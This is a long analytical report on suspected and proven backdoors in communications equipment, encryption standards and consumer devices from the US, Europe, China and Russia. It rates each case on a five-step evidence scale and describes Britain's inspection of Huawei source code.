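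The same intruders could also log in as administrators with a secret password, a separate vulnerability according to Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. An inspector could have recognised this conventional backdoor in the code, whereas the changed Q only replaced one long number with another. Juniper's first repair restored the old number but kept the generator, which the company did not promise to remove until January 2016, after criticism.

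The intruders' identity is less certain. Bloomberg reported in 2021, relying largely on unnamed sources, that they belonged to a Chinese state-linked group and that the Pentagon had pressed Juniper to include the generator. There is also no public proof that anyone decrypted a customer's traffic, though a passive listener could have done so without leaving a trace on the firewall.

### European ciphers weakened for export

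In the 1990s many governments restricted the export of strong encryption. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, designed at least two secret ciphers that met the restrictions by being much weaker than they appeared.

TEA1 is one of the original ciphers of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use worldwide. Operators of critical infrastructure use TEA1 to protect speech and commands to equipment, and some police and military forces outside Europe also use it. Only manufacturers that signed confidentiality agreements could see how it worked. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted the cipher from an ordinary Motorola radio. They broke into the radio's software, then deduced the keys to the protected module from small differences in how long the processor took to decrypt it.

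Researchers found that TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a consumer graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years. A listener who finds the 32-bit key can decrypt live and recorded traffic and encrypt forged messages.

ETSI (2023) denied that this was a backdoor, saying that export rules had determined the strength of the encryption. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, confirmed that the reduction was a condition for export and that government authorities had helped the designers. Manufacturers knew the real key length, but it was not public. He also supposed that 32 bits had been sufficient 25 years earlier. Midnight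 Blue, the researchers' company, responded by running the attack on a laptop from 1998.

The researchers have the stronger case for calling the weakness in TEA1 a backdoor. According to Dark Reading's *TETRA owner dismiss backdoor claims in vulnerability research*, ETSI's position is that the cipher was not weakened covertly because it was known to be subject to export controls. A well-informed customer might have guessed from those controls that TEA1 was weak, but not that its 80-bit key was only as strong as a 32-bit one. Alich, Askeland and colleagues call the label debatable in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, but they also note that a plain 32-bit key would have satisfied the export rules, so hiding the weakness was a choice.

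ETSI published the ciphers in 2024, including newer ones from 2022. One of the newer ciphers, TEA7, is weak because its effective key length is only 56 bits. It no longer meets the definition of a backdoor, since buyers can now read about this limit before choosing it.

TEA3, a cipher that public safety organisations outside Europe use, has a substitution table that lists one value twice and omits another, which good practice forbids. Alich and colleagues also found that a part of the cipher that should behave as one 80-bit unit splits into two 40-bit halves. They could not turn either oddity into a practical attack, so TEA3 counts as having an unexplained component, which is step 2 of the scale.

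TETRA's hidden weaknesses also affect customers who never chose TEA1. ETSI had recommended adding end-to-end encryption as a remedy. In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one version of that encryption, extracted from a Sepura radio, cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025). Networks that support several ciphers also use the same network key for all of them, so an intruder can recover the key through TEA1 and then read traffic encrypted with TEA2 or TEA3. Disabling TEA1 solves this only if the operator also replaces the keys.

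GEA-1 protected data on 2G mobile phones, and its weakness is much harder to see. An anonymous source gave the secret design to a team of academics, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, who found in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that the cipher provides 40-bit security even though its key is 64 bits long. The cipher loads the key into three registers. Two of them together should have nearly 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but they interact so that only 2⁴⁰ can occur, about 17 million times fewer.

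The design doesn't state this weakness explicitly, so it could have passed for a mistake. The researchers tested that explanation by replacing the internal wiring of the two registers with random alternatives. In a million attempts, they never found a combination nearly as weak. This is strong evidence that the weakness was intentional.

Documents also suggest that GEA-1 was deliberately weakened. A 1998 design report required the cipher to be exportable, and French rules from that year relaxed some controls on encryption that could be broken in 2⁴⁰ trials. In Vice's *Bombshell report finds phone network encryption was deliberately weakened*, an ETSI spokesperson said that export regulations had limited GEA-1's strength. The same team broke GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, with only about 35 times as much work, but found no sign that it had been deliberately weakened.

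The mobile phone standards banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. CASA's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) reports that the researchers still found it in current Android and Apple phones in 2021. By then most data travelled over newer networks with further encryption, so the danger to users was small. But the weakness remained two decades after the export rules behind it had been relaxed.

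### Phones and pagers sold as traps

Crypto AG sold real cipher machines to paying customers for decades. In two recent operations the product existed mainly to catch its buyers.

Anom was a brand of encrypted phone that the FBI secretly ran with the Australian police, using an informant who already sold such devices to criminals. According to an FBI affidavit made public in June 2021, the app attached a hidden key to every message and sent a copy to a server where police could read it. The agencies collected about 27 million messages from some 12,000 devices and announced more than 800 arrests. In March 2021, an anonymous blogger who had examined one of the phones complained that it contacted servers in countries belonging to the Five Eyes, an English-speaking intelligence alliance. The blogger called the product a scam but did not identify the police as its operators.

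On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanese authorities counted at least 37 dead over the two days, including children, and around 3,000 injured. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the pager operation.

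Hezbollah had switched to pagers because it feared Israel could track mobile phones. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a Budapest firm had made them under licence. According to a Reuters investigation from October 2024, the battery pack contained a thin sheet of plastic explosive and a detonator designed without metal parts to get past scanners. The planners also created web pages to give the unfamiliar battery a commercial history in case Hezbollah looked into its origin. Hezbollah checked the pagers for explosives and ran them through airport scanners, which raised no alarm. It noticed that the batteries drained quickly but did not treat this as a threat.

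The operation shows what a state can do to one selected buyer through a front company, but it is not evidence that other pagers from Taiwan or other electronics from Israel are compromised.

### What China and Russia allege about American products

Chinese and Russian officials regularly accuse American companies of building backdoors for the NSA. The cases above make such accusations more plausible, but each accusation still needs evidence about the product in question.

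China's internet regulator, which also questioned Nvidia about its AI chips in 2025, announced in May 2023 that products from the American memory maker Micron had serious security problems. It barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them but did not disclose what the problems were. Although this accusation is official, it gives outsiders no more to examine than an anonymous one would, so it belongs on step 1. So does a Chinese claim from April 2025 that the NSA had sent encrypted data to computers in Heilongjiang province to activate backdoors already present in Microsoft Windows. Placing that claim on a higher step would require copies of the data and of the code it activated.

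An accusation against Intel has more substance. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body with official backing, described the Management Engine in Intel's processors as a backdoor. The engine is a small separate computer inside the processor that runs beneath the operating system and, on some business computers, supports remote administration. Its existence is public, but in 2017 researchers at the Russian security firm Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that switches most of it off. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for a US government security programme. American agencies could therefore reduce a risk that ordinary customers had to accept. This justifies suspicion of the engine and a demand for the same setting, but it does not show that Intel or the NSA can use the engine to gain access to a computer. Intel denies building backdoors.

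In June 2023 Russia's security service, the FSB, alleged that Apple had helped the NSA infect several thousand iPhones, including some belonging to diplomats. Apple denied ever working with a government to put a backdoor in its products. On the same day the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that it had found spyware on its employees' iPhones after noticing odd traffic while monitoring its office wireless network.

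Kaspersky later published the chain of vulnerabilities that the spyware had used. The attackers bypassed a memory protection through an undocumented hardware function in Apple's chips. Kaspersky's researchers did not know how the attackers had learned of the function and suggested that Apple might have intended it for testing or debugging, or left it in by mistake. Kaspersky's report proves that the phones were hacked, and Apple patched the flaws, but Kaspersky did not attribute the attack to any government. The FSB's own statement remains the only public evidence for its central claim that Apple took part.

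## What has been found in Chinese and Russian products

No Chinese or Russian document comparable to the CIA's history of Crypto AG has leaked yet. Public knowledge about products from these countries comes from researchers who took them apart, a few customers' internal files, and governments that keep most of their evidence secret. In a few cases, researchers found malicious software already running. More often, they found a way in that the maker or an intruder could misuse.

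### Cheap phones and television boxes

In November 2016 the American security firm Kryptowire reported that some cheap Android phones were copying their owners' messages to China. The software came from Shanghai Adups Technology, which supplied phone makers with a firmware update system. Every 72 hours the software sent text messages, contact lists and call logs to Adups (Fortune, 2016). BLU Products, an American phone brand, said 120,000 of its phones were affected (Schneier, 2016, *Smartphone Secretly Sends Private Data to China*). Adups said its code ran on more than 700 million phones, cars and other devices, but nobody established how many of those devices copied messages.

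Kryptowire intercepted the traffic, decrypted it and traced it to servers in Shanghai. In an advisory quoted by Krebs on Security, the firm explained that antivirus programs had missed the software because they treat anything shipped with a device as safe. Adups replied that it collected the data to screen out junk texts and calls at users' request. It also told BLU that this version was meant for a Chinese phone maker, not for American phones. US authorities could not tell whether the purpose was advertising or espionage, according to *Secret Backdoor in Some U.S. Phones Sent Data to China, Analysts Say* (Apuzzo and Schmidt, 2016).

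This is step 5 on the scale, because Adups wrote the software deliberately and the data reached its servers. Kryptowire also found that Adups could install programs on the phones remotely, so the software was a backdoor whatever its purpose. The American brand name gave buyers little protection. In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission accused BLU of letting Adups keep operating on older phones without proper oversight, even after BLU had assured customers that the unexpected data collection had stopped.

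The purpose is clearer in BADBOX, a family of malware on cheap Android devices. In 2023 the security firm HUMAN Security confirmed backdoors in seven models of television box and one tablet, and saw signs of infection on at least 74,000 devices, some of them in American schools. The boxes came from Chinese factories. According to Packet Storm's *Thousands Of Android Devices Come With Unkillable Backdoor*, somebody added the backdoor to the firmware before the boxes reached resellers, but the researchers did not know where this happened.

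A successor, BADBOX 2.0, had infected more than a million devices by January 2025, and over a third of those that researchers observed were in Brazil (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). The FBI reported millions of infected devices that June, and Google put the number above ten million when it sued the operators in July. HUMAN Security points out that some devices were infected after they left the factory, through unofficial app stores.

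HUMAN Security, which partly disrupted BADBOX 2.0 with Google and other companies, describes it as a fraud operation. The operators faked advertising clicks and sold access to the owners' internet connections, so that other criminals' traffic appeared to come from ordinary homes. Such connections would also be useful to state hackers, but nobody has published evidence that the Chinese government ordered or used the infections. The operators infected cheap boxes regardless of who bought them and made money from all the buyers, as criminals usually do, whereas a spy agency would be more likely to pick out particular victims.

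### Maintenance access in ZTE phones and Huawei routers

In May 2012 an anonymous post on the website Pastebin disclosed a fixed password in the ZTE Score M, an entry-level phone sold in the United States. TechSpot reported that the password gave full control of the phone. It worked only for someone who could already run a program on the phone, for instance through a malicious app.

ZTE confirmed the hole, called it a "technical defect" and promised a patch. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, concluded that the hole was deliberate, because ZTE used it to update the phone's software. *ZTE confirms security hole in U.S. phone* (Rana, 2012) reports that he could not say whether ZTE had bad intentions or just poor developers. If he was right about the updates, the case reaches step 4, whatever ZTE's motive.

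Vodafone's dispute with Huawei in Italy is better documented. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported on Vodafone's security briefings from 2009 and 2011 about home routers supplied by Huawei. In the 2009 briefing, Vodafone listed 26 open bugs, six of them critical, and asked Huawei to remove or block Telnet, a protocol for controlling devices remotely. In early 2011 an outside contractor tested the routers and rated Telnet the greatest concern. Vodafone demanded its removal, and Huawei assured Vodafone that it had fixed the problem. Vodafone tested again and found that Telnet could still be started. Huawei then refused to remove it completely, saying it needed Telnet to configure and test the routers during manufacture, and offered to disable it afterwards.

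Bryan Littlefair, then Vodafone's chief information security officer, complained in the 2011 document that Huawei had agreed to remove the code, then tried to hide it, and was now refusing to remove it. By 2019 Vodafone was describing the episode more mildly, with a spokesperson calling it "nothing more than a failure to remove a diagnostic function" in Mobile News' *Vodafone found Huawei backdoors in equipment*. The company told Reuters, in *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*, that nobody could have reached the service from the internet, that Huawei could not have entered the Italian fixed-line network without permission, and that it had found no evidence of unauthorised access. Huawei denied concealing backdoors and said it had corrected the flaws, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that flaws remained after 2012 and also affected Vodafone in Britain, Germany,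 Spain and Portugal.

The 2011 document is the better evidence of what Huawei did, because Vodafone wrote it at the time for internal use, whereas in 2019 Vodafone was publicly opposing a ban on Huawei equipment that would have cost it a great deal. The document shows that Huawei knowingly kept the service (step 4) and that its assurances were unreliable, but not that it wanted to spy. Many makers use Telnet for diagnostics, and testers routinely look for it, so it would be a poor place to hide an espionage tool.

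In February 2020, American officials made a more serious accusation, telling the Wall Street Journal that Huawei had been able to secretly use the wiretapping interfaces in phone networks since 2009 or earlier. Equipment makers build in these interfaces because most countries require telephone companies to be able to tap a customer's calls on a lawful order, and only the telephone company should control them. Robert O'Brien, the US national security adviser, said publicly that the government had evidence that Huawei had this capability. The United States shared intelligence with Britain and Germany but did not publish it, and the officials would not say whether Huawei had ever used the access. Huawei replied that telephone companies control the interfaces and that its staff could not enter a network without the telephone company's authorisation and knowledge.

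Outsiders have no evidence to examine, so this claim belongs on step 1, like the Chinese accusation against Micron. In January 2020 the British government still planned to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks, so it apparently did not find the intelligence decisive at first.

Interception interfaces are risky no matter who makes the equipment. Vodafone's Greek network used switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated the switches' interception functions and tapped about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

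### Modems on port cranes

ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, made roughly 80% of the cranes that load and unload ships at American ports. In September 2024 the Republican majorities of two House committees published the results of a year-long inquiry into these cranes. They found that some had arrived with cellular modems that were not in the contracts and that port authorities did not know about, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Houston Herald. The committees said the modems could bypass firewalls and disrupt port operations. They also found that ZPMC had pressed ports to let it keep remote access to their cranes, particularly those on the West Coast.

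Modems are common on industrial machines, where they report faults. The committees could not establish who had installed these, and said only that ZPMC was the likely installer. ZPMC denied responsibility. It had earlier said its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk to any port (Lin, 2024, *ZPMC-made cranes pose no cybersecurity threat, says company*). The company also told the committees that it could not answer their questions without first consulting the Chinese government. An American port should expect the same obstacle if it ever has to investigate a crane, although the company's reply is not evidence about the modems.

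The US Coast Guard had been assessing the cranes separately. Rear Admiral John Vann testified in February 2024 that it had not found malware or "trojan horse type software", but he considered the cranes' remote functions vulnerable to exploitation. The Maritime Executive's *Ports Provide Context Refuting Overblown Reports of "Chinese Spy Cranes"* (2024) reports that the American Association of Port Authorities used his testimony to calm the public. The association's members have a financial interest because ZPMC's cranes cost about half as much as competitors'.

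The public evidence therefore stands at step 2, though a classified annex to the committees' report may contain more. IANS's *Chinese‑made devices pose growing security risks to Western infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, still cited the modems as an example of Chinese leverage.

Some ports argue that much of the cranes' technology comes from non-Chinese firms such as the Swiss company ABB. The committees answered that these firms send parts to China for ZPMC to install, and that some stay there for up to 18 months before delivery. So a port that chooses Swiss controls for a ZPMC crane still depends on how the parts are handled in China.

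### Robots with an undisclosed tunnel

The Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, runs a program called CloudSail whenever it starts up. CloudSail opens a tunnel through the owner's firewall to a remote access service. Anyone with a valid key could use the tunnel to control the dog and reach other computers on its network. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the formal notice of the problem, states that Unitree's documentation did not mention the tunnel and that owners had no choice about it.

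Independent researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered the tunnel and confirmed it on each other's robot dogs. An open web interface also let anyone see the dogs' locations and watch their live cameras without logging in, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree cancelled the known key and said it had shut the service down. It blamed hackers for stealing the key and called such tunnels a common feature of robots. AHA! points out that the tunnel would reopen if Unitree issued a new key, unless owners had disabled it.

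The tunnel is a backdoor because Unitree installed it without telling buyers, and the case reaches step 4. Its purpose is unknown. Makris told Axios it might just be "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called it an intentional breach of national security, but his statement to Axios offered no evidence of intent beyond the researchers' findings.

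Some claims about the G1, Unitree's humanoid robot, go beyond what was measured. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call it a covert surveillance node that sends sensor data to remote servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. They recorded ten minutes of these reports before the robot encrypted them. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the forces and temperatures in its joints, and the state of its software. The robot also has cameras, microphones and a laser scanner, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not confirm whether it sends out data from them.

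They measured about 1.03 megabits per second on the main connection during the recording. At that rate, the traffic would add up to some 39 megabytes every 300 seconds, thousands of times more than one report. The paper does not explain what the rest was. It could have been sound or compressed video, but also many other things.

Later accounts dropped the researchers' caution. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* says the research alleges that the robot regularly sent audio and video to China. Unitree disputes this and says it does not collect private or sensitive data without authorisation.

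The G1 also has ordinary vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit without Unitree's help. All units share the same Bluetooth keys, so anyone nearby can take full control of a robot, and infected robots could infect others, as Makris explains in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. He and Finisterre contacted Unitree about the vulnerabilities in May 2025 and published their findings after it stopped replying in July. More ways to take over the robot emerged in August 2026, and The Hacker News could not confirm which firmware versions fix them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

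### Two electric buses inside a mountain

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. It tested them inside a mountain facility that blocked all radio signals, to find out whether the buses could spy on people and whether someone could interfere with them remotely.

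The operator Ruter ruled out spying through the buses' cameras, which were not connected to the internet, but found a greater risk of interference. Ruter explains in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong can reach each bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update its software and diagnose faults. This connection gives access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter does not say that it stopped a bus this way. Its experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, which the provider then fixed. VDL's bus can be updated only through a physical connection, according to ScandAsia. About 850 Yutong buses operate in Norway, EVMagz reports.

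Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says the bus's communications unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. It adds that updates need the operator's approval and change only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Yutong stores its European data in Frankfurt, and a spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2025) said the company uses the data only for maintenance and improvements.

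The two accounts conflict over the power supply. A bus that loses power will stop even if nobody can reach its brakes, so Yutong would have to show that commands sent over the mobile connection cannot cut the power. An independent team could settle this by sending such commands to a bus and publishing the results. Until then, Ruter's description of the connection is credible, but the kill switch remains an undemonstrated possibility. The evidence scale does not fit this case well, because Yutong acknowledges the update channel and disputes only how much it can do.

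The test also cannot show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the Dutch bus was older and had no remote updates. Sustainable Bus notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also has remote updates, and argues that the risk comes from the technology and not from the country of origin. An update channel does carry this risk wherever the bus is made, but a government that fears sabotage in a conflict with China still has reason to care whether the company controlling the channel is in China or Germany.

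### Kaspersky and the stolen NSA files

The main Russian case concerns antivirus software from the Moscow company Kaspersky. An antivirus program must be able to read almost every file on a computer, and it often sends suspicious ones to its maker for analysis. These normal functions would be useful to a spy even without a backdoor.

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The department cited ties between company officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that allowed the state to demand the company's help. It did not publish an example of misuse.

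In October 2017, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that someone who worked for the NSA had taken secret hacking tools home and put them on a computer that ran Kaspersky's software. Russian government hackers had allegedly found the files through the software and stolen them. Israeli intelligence officers, who had broken into Kaspersky's own network, had reportedly watched Russian hackers search customers' computers for the code names of American programmes.

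Kaspersky investigated and published a different account. It said that in 2014 its software had recognised NSA malware on an American computer and uploaded an archive containing it. An analyst found source code and classified documents inside, and the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered the copy deleted. The company said nobody else received it. According to its account, the computer's owner had switched off the antivirus program to install pirated software, which infected the machine with a backdoor, so other intruders could have taken the files.

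In both accounts, secret files went from an American's computer to Kaspersky. The accounts differ on whether Russian intelligence then obtained the files through the company. If it did, the company may have cooperated or may have been hacked. Kaspersky's 2015 announcement that sophisticated intruders had entered its network gives some support to part of the newspapers' story. But nobody has published a log of the alleged searches, so the central accusation remains at step 1.

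When the US government banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, the company complained that the decision rested on the political climate and theoretical concerns. A few months later, as Kaspersky left the American market, its program removed itself from many customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus product. This showed how much power a supplier has over its customers' computers. Kaspersky had announced a transfer by email, but some customers were surprised to find a program they hadn't installed. There is no sign that the replacement harmed anyone.

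### Break-ins that needed no help from the manufacturer

China's best-documented operations against American infrastructure did not depend on Chinese products. In February 2024 the United States and its allies warned that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. They judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

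Volt Typhoon got in by exploiting flaws in equipment such as firewalls and remote access devices. The agencies named Fortinet, Ivanti, Citrix, Cisco and Netgear, all American brands. The hackers then used stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools, which made them hard to distinguish from staff. They also hijacked small routers, most of which were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates, according to the US Justice Department.

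Salt Typhoon, another group that the US government attributes to China, spied on telephone companies. By December 2024 officials had counted at least nine American victims. The hackers obtained call records, listened to some conversations and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. US officials had accused Huawei of keeping that kind of access. Agencies from thirteen countries reported in August 2025 that the group had relied on publicly known vulnerabilities, with no sign that it had needed undiscovered ones. They listed flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, including one in a Cisco product that had been public since 2018. China denies involvement in both campaigns, although the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged Volt Typhoon at a private meeting in Geneva.

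Russia's best-known attack through a supplier used an American product. In 2020 hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and about 18,000 customers downloaded them.

Removing every Chinese device from the American networks would not have kept these intruders out, so defenders of Chinese suppliers can reasonably conclude that Beijing does not need backdoors for much of its spying. The argument is weaker for sabotage, because an owner can patch a flaw and expel an intruder, but a maker that signs the updates keeps its access as long as the product is in use. Volt Typhoon is also evidence that the Chinese state wants to be able to disrupt foreign infrastructure, which is a reason to start out more suspicious of any supplier it could give orders to.

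### The cases side by side

The table uses the five-step scale. It leaves out Yutong because its update channel is not hidden, and the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon intrusions because no supplier is accused of helping with them.

| Case | Supplier | Type | Step | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG machines | Swiss, secretly owned by the CIA and BND | Weakened encryption | 5 | Decades of spying |
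| Equipment altered by the NSA | American | Interdiction | 5 | Spying, for example in Syria |
| Hezbollah's pagers | Israeli operation under a Taiwanese brand | Hidden explosives | 5 | Killed and injured people in 2024 |
| Adups | Chinese | Hidden data collection | 5 | Copied messages, purpose disputed |
| BADBOX | Chinese factories, culprit unknown | Preinstalled malware | 5 | Fraud |
| TEA1 radio cipher | European | Weakened encryption | 4 | None proven |
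| ProASIC3 chip | American | Hidden test function | 4 | None known |
| ZTE Score M | Chinese | Fixed password | 4 | None by intruders |
| Vodafone Italy's routers | Chinese (Huawei) | Diagnostic service | 4 | None known |
| Unitree Go1 | Chinese | Undisclosed remote access | 4 | By hackers, according to Unitree |
| Contec monitor | Chinese | Hidden update routine | 3 | None known |
| Port cranes | Chinese | Unexplained modems | 2 | None known |
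| Solar inverters | Chinese | Unexplained radios | 2 | None known |
| Huawei interception claim | Chinese | Secret access | 1 | Not disclosed |
| Supermicro servers | American | Planted chips | 1 | Alleged only |
| Kaspersky | Russian | Misuse of file scanning | 1 | Alleged only |
| Micron memory | American | Unspecified flaws | 1 | None disclosed |

In every case in the table where a state is proven to have used a product against its buyers, that state was the United States or one of its partners. This does not mean that China and Russia do it less. The SolarWinds attack, which is not in the table, is a proven Russian case. Most of the proof about Crypto AG and the NSA's interdiction came from leaked files that newspapers were free to print. Without those files, the Crypto AG operation would still be only a rumour. A Chinese or Russian insider with evidence of a similar operation would have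 no free press at home to take it to, and foreign journalists would find the story harder to check.

The choice of products to test skews the table in the other direction. American politicians and researchers have looked hard at Chinese brands, and the House inquiry into port cranes concentrated on ZPMC. Suppose one router model in ten has a hard-coded password, wherever it was made. Researchers who open 50 Chinese models and 5 European ones should expect to find passwords in about five of the Chinese models and at most one of the European ones. Newspaper readers would conclude that Chinese routers are worse, although the rates are identical. A fair comparison would report how many products the researchers examined, including those in which they found nothing.

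The "known use" column is least informative about sabotage. A state with a kill switch in a rival's power grid would save it for a war, because using it once would reveal it. Years of peace without an incident should therefore hardly change a buyer's estimate of whether one exists. Spying, by contrast, is worth doing every day and may leave traffic that a careful operator can record. The British phone company BT told Reuters that it had found no security breaches or unsolicited communications in more than ten years of working with Huawei. That is some evidence against routine spying through BT's equipment, but almost none about whether someone could shut the network down.

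## Inspecting software and firmware

BT's quiet decade with Huawei equipment could not rule out a function that nobody had used yet. To look for one, somebody has to open the product. A thorough inspection of software or firmware has six steps:

1. Obtain the complete source code, with the tools and settings that turn it into a working program.
2. Review the code for hidden functions and for flaws.
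3. Rebuild the program from the reviewed code.
4. Compare the result with the program installed in the device.
5. Test the running device by attacking it and recording what it sends.
6. Repeat all of this after every update.

Most outside investigators can do only part of this procedure. Claroty, for instance, had to work from the firmware it read from the Contec monitor's memory chip. Britain tried the whole procedure on Huawei's telephone network equipment and published yearly reports on the results.

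### A Huawei laboratory under British supervision

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, or HCSEC, opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre. It had 30 staff in early 2016 and 39 at the end of 2019, and they needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

An Oversight Board supervised the centre from 2014. Its chair came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, whose National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the technical work. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telephone companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016), when the centre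 needed a new director, GCHQ and Huawei agreed on three candidates, a GCHQ official chaired the interviews, and Huawei ratified the choice in Shenzhen.

The trade website Commsrisk called this arrangement unusual and described the centre's assessments as "supposedly independent". Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre and never reported a major concern, but it did not assess the quality of the technical work. Its audits did find lapses, including three reports in 2019 that reached Huawei before the centre had formally sent them to the NCSC or the telephone companies. All three concerned flaws that the centre rated as minor.

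### Was it the right code?

The centre had trouble with the first step for years. It first tried to match source code to a finished product in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters was sending only the code for features that British companies had bought. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, Huawei did not promise the full code until December 2016. When Huawei sent all the packages again in 2017, each contained more code than the one it replaced.

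The HCSEC Oversight Board nevertheless gave full assurance during this period. In 2016 it concluded that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated", and its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated that conclusion. In its *Annual Report 2018*, the board said it could give "only limited assurance".

It had two main reasons. Many products relied on another company's operating system whose regular support would end in 2020, often years before Huawei planned to retire the products. The centre also could not establish binary equivalence, which is proof that the program installed in a device was built from the inspected source code. Without that proof, reviewers may spend months inspecting clean code that differs from the code the telephone network runs.

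Binary equivalence is hard to establish because a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a chip, may write the date or a folder name into its output. Two legitimate builds from the same code can therefore differ. The British inspectors accepted differences they could explain, but Huawei's build process produced many they couldn't. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes build machines full of code left over from earlier jobs, components with the same version number but different contents, and outdated compilers that could produce different outputs from the same input. The NCSC doubted that Huawei itself knew what was in any given build.

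| Report | Product evaluations in the year covered | Builds matched to source code | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 | None yet | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | 24 | 8 | No overall improvement in quality |

The single match in the 2018 and 2019 reports was for broadband equipment, and no British company could install that software version because it depended on other versions their networks lacked. Even the eight matches in the 2020 report came from a special project for Britain. The NCSC wanted Huawei's engineering to produce matches routinely and doubted that they would continue otherwise.

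### Hundreds of flaws and no sign of sabotage

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British telephone companies in 2018. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. Huawei cut the number of complete copies to six in a later version, which still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

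The reviewers also found misleading code. Huawei's rules required safe copying functions, which check that data will fit in its destination in memory before copying it. In some places the code called a function with "safe" in its name, but a line elsewhere redefined that function as the unsafe version. The board suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice". If so, they meant to deceive whoever checked their code, but that does not show that they meant to let an intruder in.

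The NCSC said in 2019 and again in 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering, which left flaws that many kinds of attackers could exploit.

The centre normally told Huawei, the NCSC and the affected telephone companies about a flaw at the same time. In 2019 it found a flaw of national significance and withheld the full details from Huawei while British organisations assessed the danger and protected themselves. The board did not say which flaw this was, but it may have been among the critical vulnerabilities that the centre found that year in fixed-line broadband equipment. Those vulnerabilities forced telephone companies to take what the board called "extraordinary action". Huawei repaired them, but the repair added a command that switched off other protections.

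The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* was more positive about repairs. Huawei had fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, and only a quarter of the circuit boards affected by the outdated operating system still needed attention. Its summary no longer used the phrase "limited assurance", but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks.

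### Success or failure?

The NCSC called the discovery of these problems "an indication of the model working properly", and there is a good case for that view. Telephone companies learned about hundreds of flaws before anyone was known to have exploited them in Britain, and Huawei had to fix them. The NCSC also came to understand the equipment well enough that it could tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency. No customer could have learned this much from a sales contract or a security certificate.

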